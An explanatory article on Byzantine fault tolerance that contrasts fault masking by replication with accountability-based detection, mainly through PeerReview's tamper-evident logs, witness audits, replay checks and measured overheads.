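# Fault detection and accountability as alternatives to fault masking in distributed systems

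## What is the difference between masking a fault and detecting it?

A distributed system is a group of computers, called nodes, that do one job together by sending messages over a network. Email, internet routing and most large file stores work this way. With enough nodes, some will go wrong, for example when a disk garbles a file, an operator misconfigures a server or an attacker breaks into a machine. Designers have two broad ways of coping. Fault masking hides the effects of a bounded number of faults, usually by running several copies of the service and letting them vote, so that users get correct answers throughout. Fault detection lets a fault take effect, then finds that it happened and which node is responsible, so that someone can isolate or repair the node. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov draw much the same distinction in *The Fault Detection Problem* and consider the two approaches "largely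 complementary".

Accountability is detection backed by evidence that a third party can check, which makes the detection more useful. It also guarantees that a correct node is never proven faulty. A correct node is one that follows its protocol, the rules for what it should send and when.

The faults in question are Byzantine faults, the broadest kind. A Byzantine fault is any departure of a node from its assigned protocol, including lying and colluding with other faulty nodes. The departure need not be deliberate, so a node is faulty whether an intruder controls it or a bad memory chip corrupts its reply. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the general is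 loyal, it must be the order he sent. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the paper was to give the problem its new name.

### Masking by replication

The standard way to mask faults is state machine replication, which *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) explains in detail. The designer writes the service as a deterministic program, whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed and not on, for example, the time of day. Several nodes each run a copy of the program, called a replica. The replicas start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, so the correct ones produce the same output. The client, which is the program that made the request, accepts the answer that enough replicas give.

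In Schneider's account, voting alone requires 2f+1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine faults. With three replicas, for example, two correct answers outvote a false one. But voting works only if every correct replica receives every request and processes the requests in the same relative order. If one client sets an account balance to 50 and another sets it to 70, two replicas that apply the writes in opposite orders end up with different balances, although neither is faulty. The replicas therefore have to agree on the order of requests before they can vote on answers. This agreement adds the most overhead, because the replicas have to exchange messages to reach it, and one of them may be faulty.

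### Why one fault takes four replicas

The resources needed to handle a fault depend on the network. In a synchronous network, there is a known upper limit on how long a message takes, so a node that stays silent past the limit is certainly faulty. Real networks seldom guarantee such a limit. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* therefore defined a middle case, the partially synchronous network, in which either a limit exists but is unknown, or a known limit holds only after some unknown moment. A node waiting for a reply in such a network cannot tell whether the other node has crashed or is just slow.

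An agreement protocol must provide safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing wrong ever happens, which here means that no two correct nodes decide differently. Liveness means that something useful eventually happens, which here means that every correct node reaches a decision and every client gets its reply.

Three replicas, A, B and C, cannot guarantee agreement under partial synchrony if any one of them may be Byzantine. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine Agreement for n=3f in Partial Synchrony* (2019) shows why by comparing three situations.

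1. C has crashed, and A and B both start with the value 1. Liveness requires them to decide without C, and they decide 1.
2. A has crashed, and B and C both start with 0. They decide 0.
3. Nobody has crashed. A starts with 1 and C with 0, the network is delaying every message between A and C, and B is Byzantine. B sends A exactly what it would have sent in the first situation, and sends C exactly what it would have sent in the second.

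In the third situation, A receives the same messages as in the first, so it decides 1. C receives the same messages as in the second, so it decides 0. A and C disagree, which violates safety. Making the replicas wait longer would not help, because no fixed wait is guaranteed to be long enough, and if C really had crashed, they would wait forever.

Digital signatures do not help either. A digital signature is a code that a node computes from a message with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the node signed that exact message, and nobody without the private key can forge the signature. Signatures stop B from inventing messages from A or C, but B can still sign two conflicting messages of its own. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony the minimum number of nodes is the same with signatures as without.

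With a fourth replica, each replica can wait to decide until three of the four, itself included, have backed the same value. One silent replica cannot block progress, since three remain. Any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of those two is faulty, so at least one is correct, and a correct replica does not back two different requests for the same place in the sequence. Two conflicting decisions therefore cannot both have the backing of three replicas. A group big enough to settle a decision in this way is called a quorum.

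The same reasoning gives the general count. With n replicas of which f may be silent, a quorum can have at most n − f members. Two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f members, and this overlap must be larger than f to guarantee that it contains a correct replica. So n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f, and the smallest number that satisfies it is 3f+1, with quorums of 2f+1. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, arrive at the same inequality for their replication protocol, which they considered the first fast enough for real use on networks like the internet. A working protocol needs other mechanisms too, such as a way to replace a faulty leader, but the overlap determines the number of replicas. Their client needs less than a quorum. It waits for f+1 matching replies, or two with four replicas, because at least one of them must come from a correct replica.

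The 3f+1 figure applies to this kind of network, not to voting in general. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) gives the limit as fewer than half the nodes if the network is synchronous and nodes sign their messages, so three replicas can handle one fault. Decentralized Thoughts explains that the limits differ because under synchrony even one correct node can inform all the others in time. The abstract of *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* traces the higher figure to faulty nodes being able to send different messages to different nodes. If they can't do this, for instance because they must use a broadcast channel on which all nodes hear the same message, n > 2f is enough.

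In the stricter sense that matters for accountability, equivocation means signing two statements that a correct node could not both have signed. B does this in the third situation above. Once the network lets A and C communicate, they can compare B's two signed messages, and anyone with B's public key can verify that B is faulty. By then A and C have already decided differently, so the proof comes too late to preserve safety, but it does establish that B was to blame.

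### A storage node that denies having an object

A storage protocol in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) illustrates the contrast. Its put operation stores an object on a node, and its get operation retrieves it. One client puts an object on a node, and the node acknowledges it. Later a second client requests the object, and the node, which is faulty, replies that the object does not exist, even though the node still has it.

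Under masking, the storage service consists of four replicas, all of which took part in the put. The second client's request reaches all four. Three return the object, and one reports that it doesn't have it. The client accepts the object as soon as two matching copies arrive, so the user doesn't notice the fault.

Masking lets the application designer work with a system in which failures appear not to occur, an advantage that Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge. But the faulty replica is still there. Masking protocols are usually not built to identify it, so its false replies may go unnoticed for months, during which the system cannot tolerate another fault. If a second replica then fails in the same way, two of the four will reply that they do not have the object. The client waits for only two matching replies, so it will accept the false ones if they arrive first.

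Masking also depends on faults being independent. Schneider assumes that each failure affects at most one replica. To make this true against an attacker, Castro and Liskov say that every node should run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, and have its own root password and administrator. This conflicts with the basic design, in which every replica runs the same program. If all four replicas share a bug that makes them lose track of the object, the client receives four identical denials and has no reason to doubt them.

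Under detection, a single node can store the object and answer requests for it. When the second client asks for the object, the node denies having it, and for now the client does not get it. But the node must sign both its acknowledgement to the first client and its denial to the second. These two messages alone do not prove a fault, because the node's operator could claim that the denial came before the object arrived. So the node must also log everything it sends and receives, and attach to each message a signed hash of the log up to that point, called an authenticator. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint.

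An auditor, which may be any other node, collects the two authenticators from the clients and asks the storage node for its log. If the log shows the put before the get, the auditor can run the correct program on the recorded inputs and see that it returns the object, whereas the node sent a denial. If the log leaves out the put or moves it, the log no longer matches the hashes that the node signed at the time. In both cases the auditor has proof of misbehaviour, signed by the node itself, and can pass it to others, who can repeat the check. A node with such proof against it is called exposed, and correct nodes can stop dealing with it. PeerReview, the system that the three researchers built, turns this into a full protocol.

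The faulty node can also ignore the second client, which leaves no signed message to use as evidence. Other nodes can send it the same request and suspect it until it answers, but they can't tell whether it is refusing to answer or the network is slow.

Castro and Liskov's paper points out a weakness in two earlier replication systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on synchrony for correctness and excluded replicas that seemed faulty. An attacker could delay the messages of healthy replicas until the group excluded them, without breaking into any machine. An accountable system needs stronger evidence than late messages before it treats a replica as faulty.

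### Accountability as a design goal

Computer scientists had studied how to detect crashed nodes since the 1990s, and had extended this work to some special classes of Byzantine fault. The idea that a whole system should be built to assign responsibility owes most to Aydan Yumerefendi and Jeffrey Chase at Duke University. In *Trust but verify* (2004), they proposed accountability as a central design goal for networked services, alongside older security goals such as privacy and integrity. Services would keep digitally signed records of their actions, or snapshots of their internal state, which others would use to detect tampering and prove responsibility. The motive was partly contractual, because a record of who did what can be made legally binding when different organisations run different parts of a system.

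Yumerefendi and Chase returned to the theme in 2005, but conceded that general techniques, not tied to a particular application, were still elusive. Their 2007 system was therefore specific to storage. *Strong Accountability for Network Storage* describes CATS, a storage service whose server periodically publishes a signed hash of its whole state and must prove on demand that a given write is included in it. One attack they consider is a server denying a write, which CATS does not try to prevent but makes provably detectable. A faulty server may still escape detection if no client ever asks for a proof. They presented the approach as a complement to voting among replicas, which they thought vulnerable to "groupthink" if one attack compromises several replicas at once.

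Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel developed a general technique for detecting faults, the first practical one they knew of. They had in mind systems that no single party runs. *Practical accountability for distributed systems* gives the example of traffic routing between internet providers, which compete with one another and at the time resolved faults by telephone. Their 2006 paper requires a detector to be complete, meaning that whenever a correct node observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually produces evidence against at least one faulty node. The detector must also be accurate, meaning that it never produces valid evidence against a correct node.

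Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that "fault detection is weaker than masking". In their example, every copy of an important document is deleted, and proving who did it will not bring the document back. They recommend detection for harm that is limited or recoverable, such as censorship, denial of service, or freeloading by nodes that use a shared system without contributing to it. They think it may be an efficient alternative to masking in these cases because it needs fewer replicas and less coordination.

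The same paper recommends detection for systems that already mask faults. In the example of the four storage replicas, the danger was that one fault would go unnoticed until a second occurred. A detector that exposes the first faulty replica lets operators repair or replace it, which restores the system's ability to mask another fault. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as ejecting faulty nodes before the masking protocol reaches its failure bound.

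The argument seems right, though an existing masking system may not already produce the evidence. To save time, Castro and Liskov's replicas normally authenticate their messages with codes based on a key shared by sender and receiver, and use public-key signatures only when there are faults. Such a code convinces the receiver but proves nothing to anyone else because, as Yumerefendi and Chase point out, anyone who holds the shared key could have forged the message.

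## How does PeerReview catch a faulty node and prove it?

The storage node in the earlier example could still cheat. It could, for instance, keep one log for the first client and another for the second, or refuse to hand over a log at all. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) closes these gaps with five small protocols that run alongside the system's normal work.

A toy system illustrates the design. A server has a stock of ten units of some resource, such as storage space. A client requests k units. If the server has at least k left, it must grant them and reduce its stock by k. Otherwise it puts the request on hold. When a client finishes with its units, it releases them, and the server adds them back to the stock.

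Server B is faulty and has 10 units to allocate. Client A requests 5 and gets them. While A is still using them, client C requests 8, and B grants those too, bringing the total to 13. Each client received what it requested, and the two never communicate, so neither notices anything wrong.

The fault would be easy to spot if every node saw every message. Haeberlen and colleagues start from an imaginary design of this kind, FullReview, in which a trusted party relays each message to all nodes in the same order. Every node keeps a log about every other node and checks it against a formal specification of the system. The other nodes would detect B's fault as soon as it sent the second grant. But real networks have no such relay, few systems have a formal specification, and the work in FullReview grows at least with the square of the number of nodes. In PeerReview, each node instead keeps a log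 about itself, and a few other nodes, its witnesses, collect that log and check it using a working copy of the program instead of a specification.

### The six assumptions

PeerReview's guarantees rest on these assumptions:

1. Every node's program is deterministic.
2. A message from one correct node to another eventually arrives if the sender retries often enough.
3. The hash function is secure, so nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a given hash.
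4. Each node has a pair of keys tied to a unique identity, and faulty nodes cannot forge a correct node's signature.
5. Every node has access to a reference implementation of every other node's program, which is the copy used to replay that node's recorded behaviour. The copy can save a snapshot of its state and can start from one.
6. Each node has a known set of witnesses, and the node and its witnesses together include at least one correct node.

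Masking protocols usually need the first three as well. Determinism can still take some work, because a program that draws random numbers, reads the clock or runs several jobs at once may give different outputs for the same inputs. A replay would then make a correct node look faulty. To prevent this, the node records whatever the outcome depended on. It saves the seed of its random number generator in its snapshots, and logs the time of each event and the order in which jobs finished. When Haeberlen and colleagues applied PeerReview to a Linux file server, they had to write a 467-line patch for the operating system to remove its sources of randomness.

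Saving the seed lets anyone who reads it work out secrets that the node chose at random and predict its future choices. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem. It uses a coin-tossing protocol to set the seed, because a faulty node allowed to pick a new seed after each audit could pick one that suits it. The node then repeatedly applies a function that only the holder of a private key can compute but that anyone can reverse, and hashes each result to get a random number. An auditor who has the latest result can work backwards to confirm the earlier numbers, but cannot compute the next one.

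The fourth assumption prevents an exposed node from returning under a new name. A certificate that ties each public key to one identity is enough to satisfy it. For the fifth, a node can use its own program as the reference if every node runs the same protocol. Otherwise, it gets a copy of the reference from a trusted source.

The sixth assumption, that every faulty node has at least one correct witness, is much weaker than the two-thirds majority that masking needs. Witnesses don't need to vote, because the proof that one correct witness obtains will convince any other correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues noted in 2006 that f+1 auditors per node therefore suffice if at most f nodes can be faulty. If every witness of a faulty node is also faulty, PeerReview may miss that node's faults, but it still won't convict a correct node.

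Who should act as a witness depends on the system. A company that runs all the nodes can set aside some machines as witnesses. Internet providers could watch the providers they exchange traffic with, and clients could watch the servers they depend on. In a peer-to-peer system, where the participants' own computers provide the service, each node can watch the nodes whose identifiers are closest to its own. In that case, nodes must not be able to choose their identifiers, or a faulty node could place itself among witnesses that collude with it.

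### Logs and authenticators

A node's log lists everything its program receives and sends, in order, along with periodic snapshots of the program's state. Nodes may only append to it. Entry k consists of a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ such as SEND or RECV (received), and the content cₖ. Sequence numbers must increase but may skip values, so a timestamp will do. The node also computes a hash for each entry:

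hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed, public value in place of a previous hash. In this structure, called a hash chain, each hash is computed partly from the previous one, so hₖ depends on every entry up to k. If the node changes or drops an entry, every later hash changes.

PeerReview combines the hash chain with authenticators to make a node's log tamper-evident. With the chain alone, a node could rewrite its log and recompute all the hashes. An authenticator is the node's signature on the pair (sₖ, hₖ). By giving one to someone else, the node commits itself to entry k and everything before it. The holder can later ask for the last few entries and the hash that precedes them, recompute the chain, and compare the result with the signed hash. The two will differ if the node has altered, omitted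 or reordered an entry.

The formula uses H(cₖ), the hash of the content, rather than the content itself. *Duck Attack on Accountable Distributed Systems* (Kumar, Lauradoux and Lafourcade, 2017) shows that colluding nodes can exploit this. A node needs only the hash of a message to extend its chain, so two colluding nodes can log an exchange in which they sent only the hash. They can send the real messages later, for example in compressed batches that save bandwidth. The paper demonstrates the attack on AcTinG, a later protocol that uses the same kind of log, and fixes it by making each authenticator depend on the full content of earlier messages. The attack needs two faulty nodes, so it does not help B deceive A and C, which are both correct and do receive their grants.

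### Commitment

To justify granting 8 units while A still holds 5, B could invent a log entry in which A releases its units, or leave the grant to A out of the log. The commitment protocol prevents both by ensuring that the other party to every message has a signed record of it.

Before A sends its request, it logs the sending. It then attaches the hash of its previous log entry, the sequence number of the new entry, and its signature on the new entry's number and hash. B can use these to recompute the new hash and check the signature. If the signature is invalid, B must discard the message. Otherwise B logs the receipt and sends back an acknowledgement with the same items from its own log. Each side now holds an authenticator from the other that covers this exchange. B's grant to A works the same way.

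A log entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator. B can't invent a release from A, because it has no signature from A for one. It can't leave out the grant either, because A holds B's signed hash of a log that contains the grant.

### Consistency

B's next option is to keep two logs, both starting from the same public value. Acknowledgements aside, they look like this:

| Sequence number | Log that B shows A | Log that B shows C |
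|---|---|---|
| 1 | received A's request for 5 units | received C's request for 8 units |
| 2 | sent A a grant of 5 units | sent C a grant of 8 units |

Each log on its own is consistent with a correct server that had ten units and granted no more than ten. Each also matches the authenticators that B gave to the corresponding client. A log split in this way is called a forked log. But B has signed two different hashes for entry 2, h₂ in A's version and h₂′ in C's.

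The consistency protocol requires every node to eventually forward the authenticators it receives from B to B's witnesses. A and C do this without needing to know about each other, so a correct witness, W, ends up with authenticators from both. W picks the ones with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks B for all the log entries in that range. If B had kept a single log, the entries would form one chain containing the hash in every authenticator that W holds.

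B can't return a log that matches both authenticators. If it returns the log it kept for A, entry 2 has the hash h₂, but C holds an authenticator in which B signed h₂′ for the same entry. If it returns the log it kept for C, entry 2 doesn't match the authenticator A holds.

Say that B returns A's version. The final evidence against it then consists of two items:

- the authenticator from C, in which B signed sequence number 2 and the hash h₂′
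- the log segment that B returned and signed, in which entry 2 has the hash h₂

Anyone who has B's public key can verify the signatures, recompute the chain and see the mismatch. A correct node never uses a sequence number twice, so B must be faulty. The checker does not have to run B's program or know anything about grants. The evidence shows only that B equivocated about its log, not that B granted too much.

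B might try to avoid the clash by numbering the entries for A as 1 and 2 and those for C as 3 and 4. W would then ask for entries 1 to 4. But B computed the hash of entry 3 from the public starting value instead of h₂, so it cannot produce a chain that links A's entries to C's. In general, a node can connect every pair of authenticators it has signed only if it has kept a single log. B can only refuse to answer, and the challenge-and-response protocol handles that case.

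A client that colludes with B might not forward B's authenticators. So when witnesses check a node's log, they also extract every authenticator the node received from others and send each one to the witnesses of the node that signed it. This forwarding between witnesses accounts for much of PeerReview's overhead in large systems.

Special hardware can prevent equivocation. In *TNIC*, Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) designed a network card with a small trusted circuit that numbers and authenticates each outgoing message and never gives two messages on a connection the same number. They also built a version of PeerReview that uses the card. This version requires everyone to trust the card's manufacturer and supply chain, whereas the original needs only ordinary machines.

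### Audit by replay

B could also keep a single, truthful log that records all four events in order: A's request, the grant of 5, C's request and the grant of 8. This log passes the consistency check because B has hidden nothing, but the audit protocol still catches B.

Periodically, W takes the latest authenticator it has from B and asks B for all log entries since the last audit. W starts a copy of the reference implementation from a recent snapshot in the log, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones. In the example, the copy starts with 10 units, grants 5 to A and has 5 left. When C's request for 8 arrives, the copy puts it on hold, but the log shows that B granted it. The program is deterministic, so the discrepancy means B is faulty.

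Here the evidence is a snapshot and the signed log segment that follows it. Other nodes can check this evidence by repeating the replay. In their earlier paper, Haeberlen and colleagues call both this and the mismatch in a forked log a "signed confession", because the faulty node signed all the incriminating material.

With replay, the designers don't have to write a specification, but replay can only check whether a node behaves like its reference program. If the program has a bug that grants too many units, the copy will make the same mistake as the server and the audit won't detect it.

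Replay also exposed some accidental faults. Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on ePOST, a peer-to-peer email service, and found several bugs whose effects depend on the exact timing of events. Such bugs tend to occur in either the original run or the replay but not both, so the outputs differ. The ePOST developers confirmed the bugs.

Designers also have to decide how much of each node to audit. Auditing more catches more kinds of fault, but any node may request a log, so passwords, keys and private text should stay out of the audited part. In ePOST, Haeberlen and colleagues audited the layers that route messages and store data, but not the parts that encrypt mail and deliver it to the user's mail program.

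### Challenge and response

B may not answer when W asks for its log, or may never acknowledge C's request. A slow network could have the same effect, so PeerReview does not treat silence as proof of a fault. A node that gets no answer marks B as suspected and sends a challenge to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. The challenge must contain enough evidence to convince any correct node that B could answer it if B were correct.

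An audit challenge consists of two authenticators that B signed. B's signatures commit it to both log entries, so if B is not faulty, it can supply the part of the log that connects them. A send challenge consists of a message that B has not acknowledged and the information its sender attached. If B already has the message, it can resend its acknowledgement. Otherwise, it can accept the message now.

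Correct nodes suspect B until it answers. If they communicate only with nodes they do not suspect, B is cut off. It can end the isolation by handing over its log, but in the example the log would expose B.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on a system that streams video to 100 clients, each of which must forward some of what it receives to others. They had one client forward data only when its witnesses challenged it. The client still received most of the video in time, but it sent more data than if it had cooperated from the start, because it eventually had to forward each piece and also answer a steady stream of challenges.

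### Evidence transfer

So far only W may know that B is faulty, so B could keep cheating nodes that don't know. Under the evidence transfer protocol, every node periodically fetches the evidence that other nodes' witnesses have collected. In practice, it only needs evidence about the nodes it interacts with, directly or indirectly. Faulty witnesses may withhold evidence, but one correct witness is enough to supply it.

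Other nodes can check a witness's claims about B for themselves. A node that receives a proof repeats the check before accepting it, and a node that receives a challenge can send it to B directly. The node then places B in one of three states. B is exposed if there is a valid proof against it, suspected if it has not answered a valid challenge, and trusted otherwise.

Nodes eventually delete old log entries to save space, but exposure is permanent because the proof contains everything needed to check it. Suspicion can lapse once the relevant entries are deleted. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months, so that a faulty node would have to stay silent for that long after each offence to escape exposure.

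Another experiment with ePOST used three faulty nodes that stored all the readily available copies of an object but falsely replied that they didn't have it. The user who stored the object had left the system before another user looked it up. Without PeerReview, every lookup was slow because the system had to fetch the object from an archive, and this could have gone on indefinitely. With PeerReview, the other nodes exposed the three after their first false replies and stopped relying on them. The system then made new copies from the archive, and later lookups succeeded immediately.

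### Completeness and accuracy

The exact guarantees depend on what correct nodes can observe, which Haeberlen and colleagues define in terms of histories. The history of a message is the sequence of events, up to and including the sending, that its sender has committed to. A history is valid if the sender's program could have produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. Two histories of the same node are consistent if one is a prefix of the other. A message is observable if a correct node receives it, or receives a later message that depends on it through a chain of other messages.

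A node is detectably faulty with respect to an observable message m that it sent if either of these conditions holds:

- The history of m is not valid.
- The node sent another observable message whose history is inconsistent with that of m.

If B keeps one truthful log, it meets the first condition, because a correct server with 5 units left would not grant 8. If B keeps two logs, it meets the second condition, because the histories of the two grants are each valid but neither is a prefix of the other.

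The accomplices of a detectably faulty node are the nodes that the offending message or messages causally affect. The term is a little misleading because it can cover innocent nodes, such as A and C, which only received B's grants. The guarantee therefore refers to faulty accomplices.

A node is detectably ignorant if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message from a correct node, meaning that the receipt does not appear in the history of any observable message the node sends. For example, B would be detectably ignorant if it followed the protocol with A but never acknowledged anything from C.

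Completeness has two parts:

1. Every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node, and does so forever.
2. If a node is detectably faulty with respect to a message, then eventually every correct node exposes or forever suspects that node or one of its faulty accomplices.

Accuracy also has two parts:

1. No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
2. No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

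The second part of completeness guarantees the detection of only one faulty node, which may not be the one that caused the problem. Suppose that B's bad message reaches a correct node, D, only through a faulty node, X. D forwards X's authenticator to X's witnesses, who request X's log. The log should contain B's message and authenticator, which lead the witnesses back to B. The proof repeats this step for each sender, so it covers a chain of any length. But if X refuses to hand over its log, X is suspected forever, and the witnesses may never trace the fault to B.

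This cannot happen in the original example because A and C are both correct, so B has no faulty accomplice and the guarantee can only apply to B. Haeberlen and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because it allows an efficient implementation. They point out that if the number of faulty nodes is finite, those nodes can affect correct ones only for a finite time. An accomplice blamed in B's place is cut off, so B would need a new one the next time it misbehaves.

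### Why a correct node can always clear itself

A faulty witness might want to frame a correct server. To keep the server under suspicion forever, the witness would need a valid challenge that the server cannot answer. Haeberlen and colleagues prove by cases that no such challenge exists.

An audit challenge is valid only if it contains two authenticators that G signed. Nobody can forge G's signature, so both entries exist in G's log, and since G has only one log, it can return the segment between them. A send challenge contains a message, which G can acknowledge whether or not it has received the message before. Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive, so G's answer does too, and the suspicion ends. Other nodes may still suspect G for a while if the network is slow, which is why accuracy rules out only permanent suspicion.

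Exposing G would require a valid proof, and PeerReview accepts only two kinds. The first is a signed log segment and a signed authenticator with different hashes for the same sequence number. G never reuses a sequence number, so no such pair can exist. The second is a signed log segment that fails replay. G recorded its inputs and outputs faithfully and its program is deterministic, so the reference implementation will produce the same outputs as G did.

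None of these steps requires G's witnesses to be honest. But if the program is not fully deterministic, or the checker has the wrong version of the reference implementation, an accurate log could fail the replay in the last step. G would then have no way to refute the proof, which carries G's own signature.

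## What does detection cost, and when is it enough?

Detection needs fewer nodes than masking. To handle f Byzantine faults on a partially synchronous network, a masking protocol needs 3f+1 replicas, whereas detection can work with f+1 nodes, as Haeberlen and colleagues argued in 2006. The f+1 nodes are the one that does the work and f witnesses. If the working node is faulty, at most f − 1 of its witnesses can be faulty too. At least one is therefore correct, which is all that PeerReview requires. (The f+1 auditors per node in their 2006 design are one more than this argument requires.)

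The lower figure is consistent with the proof that agreement takes 3f+1 nodes, because the witnesses don't have to agree on anything. But the guarantee is weaker, since users may get a wrong answer and find out only later. The figure also depends on PeerReview's other assumptions, and on the correct witness carrying out its audits.

Masking is not always so expensive, either. In *Do Not Overpay for Fault Tolerance!* (2021), Roth and Haeberlen argue that designers of real-time systems, such as the controllers in vehicles, often pay for protection they don't need. These systems usually have firm limits on message delay, and then 2f+1 nodes are enough even for Byzantine faults. If the designers are only worried about random memory errors and not about attackers, a node can repeat each computation and shut itself down when the results differ. The error then almost always amounts to a crash, which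 is easier to mask. The saving from detection therefore depends on the network:

| Faulty nodes (f) | Detection (f+1) | Masking, synchronous network (2f+1) | Masking, partially synchronous network (3f+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 31 |

Detection also requires less capacity than masking, because the checking can be done later. Under masking, the client cannot continue until most replicas have responded, so every replica must be able to handle peak load. Under detection, one node answers immediately and the witnesses check its work during a quiet period, so each machine needs only enough capacity for the average load. The nodes also avoid the rounds of messages that replicas exchange to agree on the order of requests, and they can send their signed records in batches. Masking scales poorly by comparison, and Haeberlen and colleagues note that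 adding servers to a replica group may even reduce its throughput.

### PeerReview's measurements

Haeberlen and colleagues measured these overheads on a cluster of rack servers, with witnesses auditing every ten seconds. They compared applications running with PeerReview to the same applications running unprotected, so the results show how much overhead accountability adds, but not how much it saves compared with masking.

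PeerReview's signatures add a delay to every message. The effect is most visible with an empty request to a file server, which requires almost no work. The average round trip for such a request rose from 78 to 1,624 microseconds. With logging and dummy signatures, it took only 144 microseconds, so almost all of the increase came from creating and checking real signatures, one for the request and one for the reply. This fixed delay of about 1.5 milliseconds matters on a local network that carries many small requests, but is insignificant over the internet. A faster signature scheme, ESIGN, could do the same signing and checking in under 250 microseconds on the same machines.

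Witnesses also use processing capacity. In another test, four file servers audited one another, with two witnesses per server, while clients read small blocks of data at random. Each server handled its own requests and replayed those of two others, so the researchers expected throughput to fall to a third, and it did. When requests came in short bursts and the servers deferred audits until afterwards, they handled almost as many requests as unprotected servers. Deferral does not reduce the total work, so it helps only if the load has quiet periods, and it also delays the detection of faults.

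To measure network traffic, the researchers replayed one day of messages from a real deployment of the email service ePOST, which had 25 users. With five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Most of the increase at first came from audits. Audit traffic grows in proportion to the number of witnesses, but traffic from forwarding authenticators grows with the square of that number, because every witness of one node may have to send them to every witness of another. Storage was a smaller problem, as each node's log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or roughly 125 GB a year.

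In return for this overhead, PeerReview protected the system against the censorship and freeloading described earlier. Voting would have failed in the censorship test, because the three nodes that held the regular copies would have confirmed the false answer. PeerReview exposed those nodes even though the user who stored the object and the user who looked for it were never online at the same time. The freeloading test used only two witnesses per node. It included the client that forwarded video only when challenged and another that refused to forward anything. The other nodes exposed the second client and stopped sending it video.

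### How many witnesses are enough?

Designers of large systems often assume a limit on the fraction of nodes that are faulty, because a fixed limit on the number is hard to set. Suppose that up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be faulty. To guarantee that every fault is eventually detected, each node then needs 100 witnesses, because the members of any smaller set might all be faulty. If the system picks witnesses at random, such an all-faulty set is very unlikely, and a designer who accepts a small risk of one can use far fewer witnesses.

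Let φ be the fraction of faulty nodes, N the number of nodes and w the number of witnesses per node. All the witnesses of a given node are faulty with probability φʷ. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N nodes is 1 − (1 − φʷ)ᴺ. If the designer wants this to be at most P, solving for w gives the formula that Haeberlen and colleagues derive in their technical report:

w = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ⌉

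The outer brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With N = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and P = one in a million, the formula gives 9 witnesses instead of 100. Nine random witnesses are all faulty with probability 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, so with 1,000 nodes the risk that this happens to at least one node is about one in a million, which matches P. A system ten times as large needs one more witness per node, because w grows with the logarithm of N.

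The calculation treats the witnesses' faults as independent. If one attack can take over many nodes at once, or if faulty nodes can influence who watches them, the probability that all nine are faulty may be much higher than one in a billion. Replacing some witnesses over time helps, because a node whose witnesses all happen to be faulty will not keep them forever.

### Checking for forked logs at random

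Smaller witness sets still leave many redundant messages. The hardest case to detect is a faulty node that forks its log for a single message to an accomplice. To detect it, one of the accomplice's correct witnesses has to send the authenticator to a correct witness of the faulty node. One such transmission is enough, but with w witnesses on each side, w² are possible.

Haeberlen and colleagues therefore let each witness send an authenticator to each recipient only with some probability q. A given transmission succeeds if the sending witness is correct, the receiving witness is correct and the sender chooses to send, which has probability q(1 − φ)². If the w² attempts were independent, they would all fail with probability (1 − q(1 − φ)²) raised to the power w². To keep this at or below an acceptable probability M of missing the fault, q must be at least:

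q = (1 − M^(1/w²)) / (1 − φ)²

The conference paper prints 1 − M instead of M in the numerator, which must be a misprint because the witnesses would then send almost nothing. The technical report gives the formula as it appears here.

In the example with nine witnesses and 10% faulty nodes, setting M to one in a million gives q ≈ 0.19, so the witnesses make about 16 of the 81 possible transmissions on average. As w grows, this average approaches ln(1/M) / (1 − φ)², or about 17 here, so the number of transmissions per authenticator levels off even as the witness sets get larger.

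The formula somewhat underestimates the chance of missing a fork, though. The w² attempts are not independent, because each witness takes part in w of them and a faulty witness makes all w fail. If each witness is independently faulty with probability 0.1, the chance of missing the fork in this example is closer to one in 100,000 than one in a million. A slightly higher q would make up for this. A node that cheats repeatedly also gives its witnesses more chances to catch it.

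These formulas explain the limits that Haeberlen and colleagues report for ePOST. They assumed that each node could upload 512 Kbps, a home broadband speed, and extrapolated from the traffic they had measured with up to five witnesses. At that speed, a node could support 13 witnesses, which give the full guarantee for only about 130 nodes if 10% of nodes may be faulty. With smaller witness sets and random checks, both at a risk of one in a million, they estimated that ePOST could grow to over 10,000 nodes. The video-streaming system, which carries much more data, could reach at least 1,000.

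### Auditing unmodified programs

PeerReview also requires work from programmers. They have to connect it to the application and remove or record every source of randomness, which requires the source code and a detailed understanding of it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this work by running the whole program and its operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The software that runs the virtual machine logs every message and anything else that could affect the outcome, such as the exact point at which a hardware signal interrupted the program. An auditor with a trusted copy of the original software can then replay the run.

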